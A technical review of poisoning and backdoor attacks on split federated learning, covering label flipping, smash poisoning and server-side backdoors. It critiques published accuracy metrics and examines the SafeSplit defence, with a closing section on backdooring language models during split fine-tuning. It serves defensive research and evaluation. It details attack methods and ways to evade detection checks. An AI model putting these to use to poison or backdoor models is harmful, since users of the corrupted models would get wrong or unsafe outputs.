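A malicious client can poison SplitFed without computing an optimised update, by labelling its own data wrongly and otherwise following the protocol. Zahir Ismail and Shukla (2023) tested this kind of attack, known as label flipping, on handwritten digits and heartbeats in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning*. They published the same accuracy results in a journal article, *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning* (Zahir-Ismail and Shukla, 2025).

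The preprint gives overall accuracies, drops in accuracy and results for each class, so it is a good case for working out how to measure an attack's impact. Which attack did more damage depends on the measure used, and some of the numbers are incompatible with each other.

### Three ways to flip labels

In the targeted attack, a malicious client relabels all its examples of one class, the source, as another class, the target. Zahir Ismail and Shukla used the class that the model classified most accurately as the source and the second most accurately classified class as the target. The preprint's pseudocode also gives the source label to every example outside the source class, whereas in the text those examples keep their labels. Anyone who followed the pseudocode would build a much cruder attack.

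In the distance-based attack, the attacker measures the Euclidean distance between an input from the source class and the other inputs, then gives it the label of the farthest one. If the image farthest from a certain 1 is a 5, the attacker labels that 1 as a 5. The idea is that a label taken from a very different input harms the model more.

In the untargeted attack, a malicious client gives all its examples the same label. Zahir Ismail and Shukla also describe random flipping, but in their experiments they used the label of the class with the highest test accuracy.

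These rules for choosing classes assume that the attacker knows how accurate the model is on each class. A SplitFed client cannot make predictions alone, so it would need the main server's help to find out. Neither version of the study explains how the client would get that help.

### What the attacks did to accuracy

Zahir Ismail and Shukla divided MNIST's 60,000 training images of digits equally among ten clients. They trained a network of ten fully connected layers for 40 epochs, cutting it after the second or fourth layer. For the heartbeats, they split 26,490 electrocardiogram (ECG) samples in five classes from the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database evenly between training and testing. Five clients trained a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers for 50 epochs, with the cut at the second or third convolutional layer.

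Either 20% or 40% of the clients were malicious, which meant two or four of the digit clients and one or two of the heartbeat clients. The table gives test accuracy in percent. One entry, printed as 06.09, is evidently a misprint for 96.09.

| Dataset and cut | Malicious clients | No attack | Untargeted | Targeted | Distance-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first cut | 20% | 96.46 | 95.92 | 96.13 | 96.09 |
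| MNIST, first cut | 40% | 96.46 | 89.86 | 91.35 | 90.77 |
| MNIST, second cut | 20% | 96.54 | 95.54 | 94.89 | 95.37 |
| MNIST, second cut | 40% | 96.54 | 86.06 | 90.58 | 88.56 |
| ECG, first cut | 20% | 88.87 | 86.99 | 88.23 | 87.99 |
| ECG, first cut | 40% | 88.87 | 33.87 | 83.19 | 76.67 |
| ECG, second cut | 20% | 88.89 | 75.00 | 87.42 | 79.77 |
| ECG, second cut | 40% | 88.89 | 26.50 | 82.62 | 75.46 |

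With 40% malicious clients, the untargeted attack did the most damage in every setting. At the first ECG cut, accuracy fell from 86.99% to 33.87% when a second client turned malicious. Zahir Ismail and Shukla report no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much this drop depends on which two clients were malicious. The distance-based attack did more damage than the targeted one in seven of the eight rows.

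Both servers used plain averaging, and Zahir-Ismail and Shukla tested no defences. In the journal version, they suggest looking for anomalies in the smashed data, clustering clients by that data or using robust aggregation. Their results are therefore an undefended baseline, which Khan and colleagues did not report for their own attack.

Accuracy under attack was lower at the second cut in all twelve comparisons, which Zahir Ismail and Shukla attribute to clients holding more layers. But they describe a main server that averages the server-side models, as in SFLV1. With plain averaging, this is equivalent to federated averaging wherever the cut lies, so moving the cut should make no difference to an attacker who only flips labels. Either their system worked differently from the description or something else varied between the runs.

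### Points and percentages

Zahir Ismail and Shukla report an "accuracy drop" for each attack without giving a formula. At the first ECG cut, the untargeted attack lowered accuracy from 88.87% to 33.87%, a difference of 55 percentage points. They report the drop as 61.89%, which is 55 divided by 88.87, so it is relative to clean accuracy. Khan and colleagues and Wan and colleagues use the same term for the difference in percentage points.

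Recomputing all 24 drops shows that 19 match the relative formula to within 0.01. The other five, which the journal version repeats, match neither definition.

| Setting | Accuracy | Drop in points | Relative drop | Printed drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first cut, untargeted, 40% | 96.46 → 89.86 | 6.60 | 6.84% | 7.08% |
| MNIST, second cut, untargeted, 20% | 96.54 → 95.54 | 1.00 | 1.04% | 0.62% |
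| MNIST, second cut, untargeted, 40% | 96.54 → 86.06 | 10.48 | 10.86% | 11.48% |
| ECG, first cut, distance-based, 40% | 88.87 → 76.67 | 12.20 | 13.73% | 11.48% |
| ECG, second cut, untargeted, 40% | 88.89 → 26.50 | 62.39 | 70.19% | 71.31% |

Most of these errors are small, but the fourth affects a conclusion. Going by the printed drops for the distance-based attack on heartbeats, 11.48% and 15.11%, moving the cut added 3.6 points of damage. Correcting the first figure to 13.73% reduces that to 1.4 points.

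Mixing the two definitions causes larger errors. The worst printed drop for heartbeats is 71.31%, while Khan and colleagues' drop for VGG11 at the third cut under the trimmed mean is 46 points, from 67% to 21%. Comparing these two figures directly makes the heartbeat attack look far more damaging. The gap shrinks to 62.39 against 46 when both drops are measured in points, and nearly disappears, at 70.2% against 68.7%, when both are measured as relative drops. The choice of unit therefore accounts for most of the apparent gap, and the experiments differ in too many ways for any of these comparisons to show which system is weaker.

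Both definitions are valid. The absolute drop is the net share of all test inputs that the attack turned from right to wrong, and the relative drop is that net loss as a share of the inputs the clean model classified correctly. The two are close when clean accuracy is near 100%, as on MNIST, but the relative drop is almost twice the absolute drop when clean accuracy is 52%.

Attacks on the same system rank the same whether we report the drop in accuracy or the accuracy after the attack, because clean accuracy is the same for all of them. The choice matters when we compare defences, cuts, architectures or datasets, where clean accuracy differs. Khan and colleagues reported drops, arguing that accuracy after the attack would be unfair to models and splits that started lower.

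### Results for each class

Overall accuracy can conceal severe damage to one class. A class's recall is the share of its test examples that the model classifies correctly, and accuracy is the average of the recalls, weighted by how common each class is:

accuracy = Σₖ (share of class k in the test set) × (recall of class k)

With 40% malicious clients, the targeted attack at the first ECG cut left accuracy at 83.19% but reduced recall for heartbeat category 1 from 0.99 to 0.15. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would see a drop of less than six percentage points while the model missed 85% of the heartbeats in that category.

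The formula can show whether these numbers are consistent, a check that neither version of the study includes. Zahir Ismail and Shukla do not report the class mix of their test set, but Abuadbba, Kim and colleagues drew the same number of heartbeats in the same five classes from the same database in *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models* (2020), and *Split Without a Leak* (2023) reuses that set. The test half of that set has 3,000 heartbeats in each of four classes and 1,245 atrial premature contractions, which are category 3 if the numbering follows the preprint's list. The last row of the table applies this mix to the recalls at the first ECG cut.

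| | No attack | Untargeted | Targeted | Distance-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, category 0 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Recall, category 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Recall, category 2 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Recall, category 3 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Recall, category 4 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Stated accuracy with 40% malicious clients | 88.87% | 33.87% | 83.19% | 76.67% |
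| Accuracy implied by the recalls | 88.5% | 28.4% | 53.8% | 62.0% |

The recalls match the stated accuracy well without an attack but differ from it by 29 points under the targeted attack. A different class mix cannot explain this gap. Under the targeted attack, only category 4 has a recall above the stated accuracy of 83.19%, so it would have to make up much of the test set. But the model also had a fairly high recall of 0.55 on category 4 under the untargeted attack.

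Of all the mixes that give 83.19% accuracy under the targeted attack, 77.3% category 4 and 22.7% category 0 gives the lowest accuracy under the untargeted attack. That accuracy would be 0.773 × 0.55 + 0.227 × 0.15, or 45.9%, well above the stated 33.87%. Allowing for rounding lowers this minimum only to about 45%. The preprint does not state what share of clients was malicious in the per-class results, but the accuracies for 20% malicious clients don't fit either. At the second cut, the same calculation gives a minimum of 39.8%, also well above the stated 26.50%.

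The digits are simpler to check because the ten classes in MNIST's test set have known, nearly equal sizes, so accuracy should be close to the average recall. The recalls match the stated accuracies to within about half a point for the clean model and the targeted attack at both cuts, and for the distance-based attack at the second cut. For the untargeted attack, the recalls imply about 84% accuracy, but the stated accuracies are 89.86% and 86.06%. These two figures also can't both be right for the same test set, because the recalls for all ten digits are identical to two decimal places at both cuts.

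The accuracies and per-class results may come from different runs or epochs. Whatever the reason for the mismatch, the contrast between 83.19% accuracy and 0.15 recall is unreliable, and so is the conclusion that distance-based attacks do more damage than targeted ones on heartbeats. The distance-based attack lowers accuracy more, but the targeted attack lowers mean recall more at the first cut, to 0.57 compared with 0.64. The journal version shows the per-class results only as charts, which makes the mismatch harder to notice.

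Where the recalls do fit, they show what accuracy could not, that the targeted attack on digits evidently harmed classes it was meant to leave alone. By the stated rule, the source class should be 6, which had a clean recall of 1.00. At the first cut, recall fell by 7 points for class 6, but by 12 points for class 5 and 9 points for class 9.

### Source-class recall and attack success rate

Other studies report consistent numbers that show how little accuracy can fall when an attack succeeds. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) had ten clients train the last layer of an image model on ten kinds of sketches, while malicious clients relabelled circles as donuts. When every client was malicious, the model classified 97.8% of circles as donuts, yet accuracy fell only from 97.62% to 87.92%. Circles made up a tenth of the test images, so misclassifying nearly all of them could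 lower accuracy by little more than the observed 9.7 points.

An attack on a single class lowers overall accuracy less when that class is rare. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) states that if a model misclassifies every example of a class that makes up a share β of the data, accuracy falls by at most β, provided the attack leaves the other classes intact. Trucks make up 2.7% of the vehicles in the paper's traffic recordings, so a model could mistake every truck for a car and lose less than three percentage points of accuracy.

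Accuracy can understate the damage from label flipping, because a model biased towards the attacker's chosen label also classifies more examples of that class correctly. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) describes an attack that relabels dogs as cats in CIFAR-10. With 40% malicious clients, recall for dogs fell by 69.2 points to 0%. Dogs make up a tenth of the test set, so this loss alone would lower accuracy by about 6.9 points, but accuracy fell by only 3.9, from 78.3% to 74.4%. With 10% malicious clients, recall fell by 6.12 points for dogs and rose by 3 for cats.

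Source-class recall, which the defence study *GShield* (2025) also uses, captures this damage but not where the errors went. An attacker who wants dogs classified as cats gains nothing if the model calls them horses. The attack success rate counts only the errors the attacker wanted:

attack success rate = (targeted inputs that receive the attacker's label) / (all targeted inputs)

For label flipping, the targeted inputs are the test examples of the source class. For a backdoor, they are examples from other classes to which the tester has added the trigger.

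An attack's success rate should be compared with a background rate, because an unpoisoned model makes some of the same errors. In the dog-and-cat experiment, the clean model mistook 200 dogs for cats, a fifth of the dogs in the test set, but only 16 aeroplanes for birds. A 25% success rate would therefore be much stronger evidence of damage for aeroplanes than for dogs. Perifanis and Pavlidis measured a background rate of 0.60% for circles, so the attack accounts for almost all of their 12.60% success rate with three malicious clients out of ten.

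They also found that the share of malicious clients does not always indicate how strong an attack is. With five malicious clients, the success rate stayed at 0.60%, because those five held only 21.4% of the circles. The three malicious clients in the more successful attack held 64.3%. Reports of label-flipping tests should therefore give the share of the source class that the attacker relabels.

### The F-score and uneven classes

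Untargeted attacks have no source class, so a measure of their damage has to cover all classes. If one class dominates the test set, overall accuracy mostly reflects that class. In an experiment in *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), one CIFAR-10 class had ten times as many images as each of the others. Under attack, accuracy on that class was still 64.3%, while mean accuracy over the ten classes fell from 52% to 27%.

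Mean recall weights all classes equally but does not penalise a model for overusing a label. Under Zahir Ismail and Shukla's untargeted attack at the second ECG cut, the model put most heartbeats in category 3. Recall for that category rose from 0.50 to 0.98, while precision, the share of heartbeats labelled category 3 that belonged there, fell from 0.40 to 0.11.

The F-score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). For category 3 it fell from 0.44 to 0.20, so it shows damage that recall did not. The macro F-score is the unweighted average of the F-scores of all classes. It suits untargeted attacks on uneven data, but it can hide a targeted attack when there are many classes. If the F-score of one class out of a hundred falls from 0.90 to zero and the others do not change, the macro F-score falls by only 0.009.

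### The floor effect

How far accuracy can fall depends on where it started, because an untargeted attack that destroys everything the model has learned usually leaves its accuracy near chance, which is 10% for ten equally common classes.

Wan and colleagues' results show how this distorts comparisons. The optimised attack cut the accuracy of Krum's model by 42.13 points, to chance level, while MISA cut the accuracy of the median's model by 37.86 points but left it well above chance. The drops look similar only because Krum's model had no more accuracy to lose.

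Dividing the drop in accuracy by the gap between clean accuracy and chance accuracy corrects for this. The scaled drop is (A₀ − A₁) / (A₀ − c), where A₀ is clean accuracy, A₁ is accuracy under attack and c is chance accuracy.

| Attack and rule | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop in points | Relative drop | Scaled drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised attack, Krum | 52.13% | 10.00% | 42.13 | 80.8% | 100% |
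| MISA, median | 72.79% | 34.93% | 37.86 | 52.0% | 60.3% |
| MISA, trimmed mean | 73.78% | 40.81% | 32.97 | 44.7% | 51.7% |
| MISA, Krum | 52.13% | 36.94% | 15.19 | 29.1% | 36.1% |

The relative drop also separates the first two attacks, but it reaches only 80.8% for a model that the attack has reduced to guessing, while the scaled drop reaches 100% for the same model. The scaled drop can exceed 100% because a model that has learned consistently wrong labels does worse than chance.

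When classes are uneven, the sensible floor is the accuracy of always choosing the most common class. In Dahme's data, 84.4% of the vehicles are cars, and the clean model's accuracy is 87.6%, only about three points above the floor. A scaled drop would magnify tiny differences here, so per-class measures are a better choice.

Scaling does not make a drop suitable for ranking defences, because under MISA Krum still looks more robust than the more accurate trimmed mean.

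### Matching the metric to the attacker's aim

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes availability attacks, which disrupt a system's service to its users, from integrity attacks, which make it produce the outputs the attacker wants. Untargeted poisoning attacks are mostly availability attacks, targeted poisoning and backdoors are integrity attacks, and no single metric works for both kinds.

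| Metric | Definition | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | A₁ | Comparing defences against untargeted attacks on one task | Hides damage to small classes |
| Absolute drop | A₀ − A₁ | Comparing untargeted attacks on one system | Cannot be large if A₀ is low |
| Relative drop | (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ | Showing what share of correct answers an attack cost | Stays below 100% at chance |
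| Scaled drop | (A₀ − A₁) / (A₀ − c) | Comparing untargeted attacks across systems | Unstable when A₀ is close to c |
| Macro F-score | Mean of 2PR / (P + R) over all classes | Untargeted attacks on uneven classes | Can hide the loss of one class among many |
| Source-class recall | Correct source-class examples / all source-class examples | Targeted label flipping | Does not show which label the errors received |
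| Attack success rate | Targeted inputs given the attacker's label / all targeted inputs | Targeted attacks and backdoors | Misleading without a background rate |
| Detection rate | Malicious clients flagged / all malicious clients | Defences that exclude clients | Does not measure damage |
| False-positive rate | Honest clients flagged / all honest clients | Defences that exclude clients | Does not measure damage |

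Measuring a targeted attack requires at least two of these metrics, one for the targeted inputs and one for the rest. When every client in Perifanis and Pavlidis's experiment planted a backdoor, the attack's success rate reached 54.71% while accuracy fell by 0.8 points. The small drop helps the attacker because it keeps the backdoor hidden.

Detection rate and false-positive rate should also be reported together, because a defence that flags every client has a perfect detection rate. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious, and a defence detects 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 10%. It excludes 18 attackers and 8 honest clients. When nobody attacks, it still excludes about 10 honest clients each round. The benchmark *BackFed* (2025) therefore measures false positives separately in rounds without malicious clients.

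A defence can protect a model well without detecting malicious clients. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's experiments, FLTrust gave every client some weight in every round, so its detection rate was zero. Yet with half the clients malicious, it reduced the backdoor's success rate from 31.27% to 4.02%. Ranking defences by detection rate would put FLTrust below any that excluded some malicious clients, even if they gave little protection.

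### Which round to measure

Accuracy and success rates vary from round to round, especially when the server samples only a few clients each time. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, five of 50 clients took part in each round. Final source-class recall was on average 12.08 points lower on CIFAR-10, and 24.46 points lower on Fashion-MNIST, if at least one malicious client took part in the last round than if none did. When the attack relabelled coats as shirts, recall for coats was 51.5% with a malicious client in the last round and 89.6% without one. A score from the final round alone could therefore make the same defence look weak or strong, depending on which clients the server sampled.

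Averaging over several rounds reduces this problem. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) proposes reporting the mean and variance over the last 10% of rounds, and *BackFed* averages the success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack. An average can still mislead if the attack has not finished taking effect. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's backdoor experiment with half the clients malicious, the success rate with plain averaging as the aggregation rule rose from 27.31% in round 40 to 31.27% in round 50, when training stopped. A plot of the metric over all rounds would show whether it had levelled off.

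### What "evading the classifier" should mean

Zahir Ismail and Shukla conclude that untargeted and distance-based attacks are better than targeted ones at "evading" the classifier's outcomes. Evasion usually means altering test inputs to fool a classifier, and NIST uses the word this way too, but they altered no test inputs.

The natural measure of evasion is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly before an attacker changes them and incorrectly afterwards. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) gives almost this definition for tampering at test time but calls it the attack success rate, a name that poisoning studies use for a different quantity. The measure works at test time because the model stays the same, but it is less suitable for poisoning, where it would compare two separately trained models that would disagree on some inputs even without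 an attack.

A malicious client can also evade a defence by sending updates or smashed data that the defence fails to flag, and the detection rate measures this. "Misclassification" is the clearer word for the effect of poisoning on the finished model, provided the study reports which inputs the model gets wrong and whether it gives them the label the attacker wanted.

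## Attacks through the data that clients send: smash poisoning and backdoors

Label flipping does not directly alter the smashed data, but a client can alter them before sending them, an attack that Khan and colleagues left for future work. Wu, Yuan and colleagues called this smash poisoning in *Evaluating Security and Robustness for Split Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* and tested it on four datasets, alone and combined with older attacks. An earlier attack, MISA, shifts smashed data towards a class average, while smash poisoning shifts them along the gradient of the loss.

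### How smash poisoning works

The attack uses the gradient that the main server returns at each training step. This gradient gives the change in the loss for a slight change in each number in the smashed data. An honest client uses it to reduce the loss, while the attacker performs gradient ascent, adding it to the smashed data to increase the loss.

According to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, the attacker uses gradients from the past. The protocol leaves little choice, because the server computes the gradient for a batch only after the client has sent that batch. In its simplest form, the attack would be

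z′ = g(x) + ηḡ

where ḡ is a gradient from earlier training, or an average of several, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose the smashed data consist of two numbers, 0.5 and 1.2, the past gradient is (0.2, −0.1) and η is 2. The attacker sends 0.9 and 1.0. If the old gradient still applied, the loss would rise by about 2 × (0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.1. It may not apply, because it came from an earlier version of the model and perhaps from other examples.

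A higher loss on one batch does not necessarily damage the model. If the labels are correct, the attack resembles adversarial training, in which developers add perturbations that raise the loss to make a model more robust, so a small perturbation might do little harm. Wrong labels remove the robustness benefit, which may explain the survey's report that adding label poisoning made the attack significantly stronger.

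Wu and colleagues tested seven attacks. Four poison a single target, which is the dataset, labels, weights or smashed data. The other three, DatasetSmash, LabelSmash and WeightSmash, each add smash poisoning to one of the other attacks. Most of the seven either disrupted models that had already converged or kept accuracy down after the attack ended. Wu and colleagues name weight poisoning, WeightSmash and LabelSmash in their summary of these results, but not smash poisoning by itself. Weight poisoning was damaging on its own, so the success of WeightSmash does not show how much smash poisoning contributed. Measuring that contribution would require comparing each hybrid with its parts, as Wan and colleagues did for MISA.

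The size of the bottleneck is the setting most directly relevant to smash poisoning among those that Wu and colleagues found to affect robustness. The bottleneck is a narrow layer that compresses the smashed data, so its size determines how many numbers an attacker can alter for each example. Well-chosen defences from federated learning helped, and Wu and colleagues designed another that filters out malicious smashed data, but the damage was still hard to eliminate entirely.

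### Timing and recovery

If damage can outlast an attack, a single accuracy figure from the end of training is not enough to describe the damage, because the figure depends on when the attack started, when it stopped and how long honest training continued afterwards.

Experiments on federated learning show that poisoning late in training can damage the final model more than poisoning early. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, malicious clients flipped labels either only before round 75 or only after it. Early flipping lowered source-class recall, but the model recovered quickly once the flipping stopped. Late flipping could leave the final model substantially worse. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 model for release at round 200 and compared poisoning in the first 120 rounds with poisoning in later rounds. The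 late attack did more damage to the victim class in the released model.

The paper attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Forgetting removes the effects of poison as well as useful knowledge. An attacker who starts too late also does badly, because poisoning usually takes several rounds to work.

Recovery from early label flipping was quick, whereas the damage in SplitFed lasted. The split may not be the cause, since weight poisoning can move a model much further than wrong labels can. Researchers would have to run the same attack for the same rounds in both systems to find out.

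Measuring recovery requires a second training run with the same settings and no attack. The damage at round t is the accuracy of the clean run minus that of the attacked run. Comparing the attacked model's accuracy with its accuracy before the attack would underestimate the damage if the clean model kept improving.

Suppose two attacks stop at round 100, each having done 20 points of damage. The damage from the first then halves every 10 rounds, and the damage from the second halves every 50. A test that ends at round 100 would rate the attacks equal, but by round 150, 0.6 points of damage remain from the first and 10 from the second. A report should therefore give the damage when the attack stops, the damage at the end of training, and the number of rounds until the damage stays below a stated tolerance, such as one point.

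*FL-WBC* (2021) instead measures an attack's persistence by how much the attack has changed the model's parameters by a given round. In its analysis of federated learning, the effect of one malicious round lasted for several rounds. This measure can reveal damage that accuracy misses, but a change of the same size can cause many wrong predictions or none.

### Backdoors in split learning

Training on honest clients' data may do little to remove a backdoor. If an attacker relabels dogs as cats, honest clients' correctly labelled dogs help correct the model. But few honest clients, if any, have images that contain a backdoor attacker's trigger, so their data provide almost no examples that would correct the backdoor.

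Planting a backdoor in SplitFed is simple when clients hold the labels. A malicious client adds a trigger to some of its images, gives them the target label and otherwise follows the protocol.

Many published attacks concern vertical split learning, in which clients hold different information about the same people. Shabbir and colleagues give the example of a bank and an online shop that jointly train a credit-scoring model. The client may not have the labels, so an attacker has to infer which examples belong to the target class. *SecureSplit* (2026), a defence for split learning, assumes that the attacker has a small labelled dataset for this purpose.

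*ProtoGuard-SL* (2026), a defence for the vertical setting, distinguishes attacks that alter the inputs from attacks that alter the embeddings (smashed data). Some embedding attacks also need a malicious client to replace an honest embedding with the trigger at test time. In the vertical setting, that client helps make predictions about other parties' customers. A SplitFed client supplies embeddings only for its own inputs, so this kind of trigger would affect only the attacker's predictions. A trigger in the image itself can affect anyone who uses the finished model.

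### How SafeSplit detects a backdoor

*SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) is a defence for U-shaped split learning in which clients take turns. The client holds the first layers (the head) and the last layers (the tail), and the server holds the middle layers (the backbone). Each client passes its head and tail to the next client. With N clients, SafeSplit works as follows.

1. The server stores the backbone after each client's turn and keeps the last N.
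2. It computes how each turn changed the backbone and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the changes as a sum of waves. It keeps only the low frequencies.
3. It gives each backbone a frequency score, the sum of the distances between its low-frequency changes and the N/2 + 1 most similar ones.
4. It measures the angles between backbones, θ = arccos(B · B′ / (‖B‖ ‖B′‖)), and computes a rotational score from how fast these angles change between turns.
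5. A backbone passes if it is among the N/2 + 1 lowest on both scores. The next client starts from the most recent backbone that passes, together with the matching head and tail.

The frequency check relies on earlier findings that new behaviour mostly changes a network's low frequencies. A backdoor contradicts what the model has learned from honest clients, so planting one should require unusually large changes. The rotational check looks for abrupt changes in direction, which an attacker cannot hide by making its update smaller. Clients that fail either check can take part again in later rounds, which limits the harm from false alarms.

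Rieger and colleagues mostly used ten clients, two of them malicious. They tested pixel triggers, which are coloured rectangles in the image, and a semantic trigger, a natural feature of the scene. The semantic backdoor made the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. The table gives percentages.

| Dataset and trigger | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SafeSplit | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, SafeSplit |
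|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, semantic | 59.3 | 0.0 | 66.6 | 62.7 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel | 100.0 | 0.3 | 66.6 | 66.4 |
| MNIST, pixel | 86.2 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| FMNIST, pixel | 79.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100, pixel | 93.3 | 0.1 | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs), pixel | 30.0 | 0.6 | 58.0 | 63.7 |

SafeSplit nearly eliminated the backdoors in all six tests, but it also lowered accuracy somewhat. The CIFAR-10 model reached 69.3% accuracy without an attack or a defence. The semantic backdoor lowered this to 66.6%, and adding SafeSplit lowered it to 62.7%. SafeSplit also reduced accuracy to 66.6% when nobody attacked. Rieger and colleagues do not consider this drop significant, though it is as large as the one the backdoor caused.

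The passing rule may explain part of this drawback. With ten clients, at most six of the last ten backbones can pass each check, so at least four fail even when all clients are honest. Rieger and colleagues write that SafeSplit excludes honest work only occasionally, but give no false-positive rate. The server rolls back only when the newest backbone fails, so the rate could be low if the failures are mostly older backbones.

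When Rieger and colleagues added a red rectangle to test images, an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model classified 10.5% of them as the target class, bird. This background rate is far above the 0.3% in the table, so it evidently varies between models, and a test should measure it for each model and trigger.

Another experiment supports the idea that honest data can counteract some attacks but not others. For every pair of classes in CIFAR-10, attackers tried to make the model swap the two. Without a defence, they succeeded for only 22.7% of images on average, which Rieger and colleagues attribute to the honest clients' correctly labelled examples. SafeSplit reduced the average success rate to 3.8%, close to the unpoisoned model's 3.4%.

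### How hard the attackers tried

Rieger and colleagues also tested SafeSplit against attackers who adapted to it by adding a penalty to their training loss for looking suspicious on the frequency check, the rotational check or both. In some tests, the attackers also knew the server's backbone, which a real client would not. SafeSplit reduced the backdoor's success to 0% in every test.

They also varied the share of poisoned examples in the malicious clients' data. Without a defence, the semantic backdoor succeeded 85.3% of the time when 25% of the data were poisoned, 88.7% at 50%, 59.3% at 75% and 24.0% at 100%. The table above therefore reports a weaker attack, at 75%, than the versions at 25% and 50%, although SafeSplit stopped all four. A more serious gap is that they tried no share below 25%, even though the backdoor was still highly effective at 25%. A lower share would change the backbone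 less and might escape both checks.

For comparison, the SafeSplit paper adapted three defences from federated learning, including Krum and FreqFed, which, like SafeSplit, examines low frequencies. It gave FreqFed the same rollback procedure as SafeSplit, which made that comparison fairer. SafeSplit was the only defence that stopped the backdoor.

### Why SafeSplit does not carry over directly to SplitFed

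SafeSplit depends on clients taking turns. Each client starts from a different model, so the server cannot compare their updates directly, as it would in federated learning. If the server waited until the end of the round to look for attackers, every client after the first malicious one would have trained on a poisoned model. SafeSplit avoids this by rolling back after each turn.

This problem does not arise in SFLV1 because all copies of the server-side model start the round from the same weights. The main server can compare their updates directly and drop a suspicious one before averaging. Rolling back to one client's model would needlessly discard the other clients' updates.

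SFLV2 is closer to sequential split learning, but only its server side processes clients one at a time. If the main server rolled back its half of the model after a malicious client's turn, the fed server would still include that client's layers in its average unless the two servers shared the result of the check. There would also be no matching head to restore, since the next client already has its own copy.

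The random order of clients in SFLV2 is another difficulty for SafeSplit. SafeSplit uses a fixed order, so the last ten backbones always come from ten different clients, and an honest majority of clients guarantees an honest majority of backbones. With a random order, the same client can produce two of the last ten, so four malicious clients out of ten could produce as many as eight. Halfway through a round, the chance that they produce at least six is about 9%. Rieger and colleagues found SafeSplit effective with 40% malicious clients, but this result does not cover a random order.

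To work in SplitFed, SafeSplit would therefore need a new way to choose which backbones to compare and a way to exclude the same client at both servers. Testing it unchanged would show little about whether its two checks can detect SplitFed backdoors.

### When the server is the attacker

A malicious server can also try to plant a backdoor, even though it has no access to the clients' images. *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek, 2023) tests an attack in which the server trains a fake client on images that contain a trigger. The server combines the fake client's loss with the honest client's, so that the returned gradient might train the honest client's layers to recognise the trigger.

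The attack worked mainly on MNIST, where its success rate reached 100%, and mostly failed on FMNIST and CIFAR-10. It generally weakened as clients held more layers. With LeNet on MNIST, it was effective at the first two cuts and failed completely at the third. Tajalli and colleagues suggest that when clients hold only a few layers, a simple trigger passes through them to the poisoned server-side model, even if those layers have never learned to recognise it. When they retrained only the last layer of a backdoored model on clean MNIST data, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 57.41%.

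The position of the cut had the opposite effect in a later attack. In *Chronic Poisoning*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a shadow model on the server to recognise the trigger, then used the returned gradients to make the client's layers imitate that model. When they moved the cut in a ResNet18 network from before the first residual block to after it, the backdoor's success rate rose on all four datasets (from 86.8% to 91.8% on CIFAR-10). They argue that the extra client layers had more capacity to encode the trigger.

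The two results are compatible if the effect of the cut depends on whether the attack can change the client's layers. As the client holds more layers, an attack that cannot change them loses influence, while one that can may benefit. Yu and colleagues tested only two cuts, so the rise may not continue at deeper cuts. Still, anyone claiming that an early cut is safer needs to specify the attack and who carries it out. The early cut that helped against malicious clients in Khan and colleagues' experiments was also the one that most helped the malicious server in Tajalli and colleagues' experiments.

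### Language models

The attacks described so far all target classifiers, mostly for images. Split learning is now also used to fine-tune large language models, which are too big for many organisations to train alone. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* lists label flipping, smash poisoning, MISA and backdoors as threats to this fine-tuning. However, it marks none of the poisoning or backdoor attacks as designed for language models or tested on them. The survey considers the ideas transferable in theory, but it does not show that the attacks work on language models.

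Results from image classifiers may not transfer to language models. A language model usually learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, so its labels are the input text shifted by one position. Uploading those labels would give the server the private text. The survey therefore considers it essential to keep labels with the client, which rules out defences that sort smashed data by class.

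The attacker's aims also change when the model generates text. Shifting every label by one class makes sense when the task is classifying ten digits, but doing the same to tokens would mostly teach the model to write nonsense. A backdoor that makes the model produce a false statement or unsafe code when a certain phrase appears would be more useful to the attacker. A test would then have to judge whole outputs, since no single predicted class shows whether the attack succeeded.

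Fine-tuning also starts from a model that has already learned a great deal, so Wu and colleagues' finding that several attacks disrupt converged models is relevant. But nobody can tell from image classifiers how large the effect would be in fine-tuning.

### Which attacks a test suite needs

A test suite for SplitFed should cover every channel through which a client can do damage and leave out attacks that add little. The table applies this rule to attacks by clients and servers.

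| Attack family | Include? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, targeted and untargeted | Yes | Requires no special skill and works in both SplitFed and federated learning |
| Optimised weight poisoning | Yes | Did most of the damage in Wan and colleagues' tests |
| Smash poisoning | Yes | Exploits the channel that the split creates |
| Hybrids of smash poisoning with labels and with weights | Yes | Can do more damage than the separate attacks combined |
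| Backdoors with pixel and semantic triggers | Yes | Can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged |
| Untargeted noise in the inputs | Optional | A client that controls its smashed data and weights can reproduce the effect |
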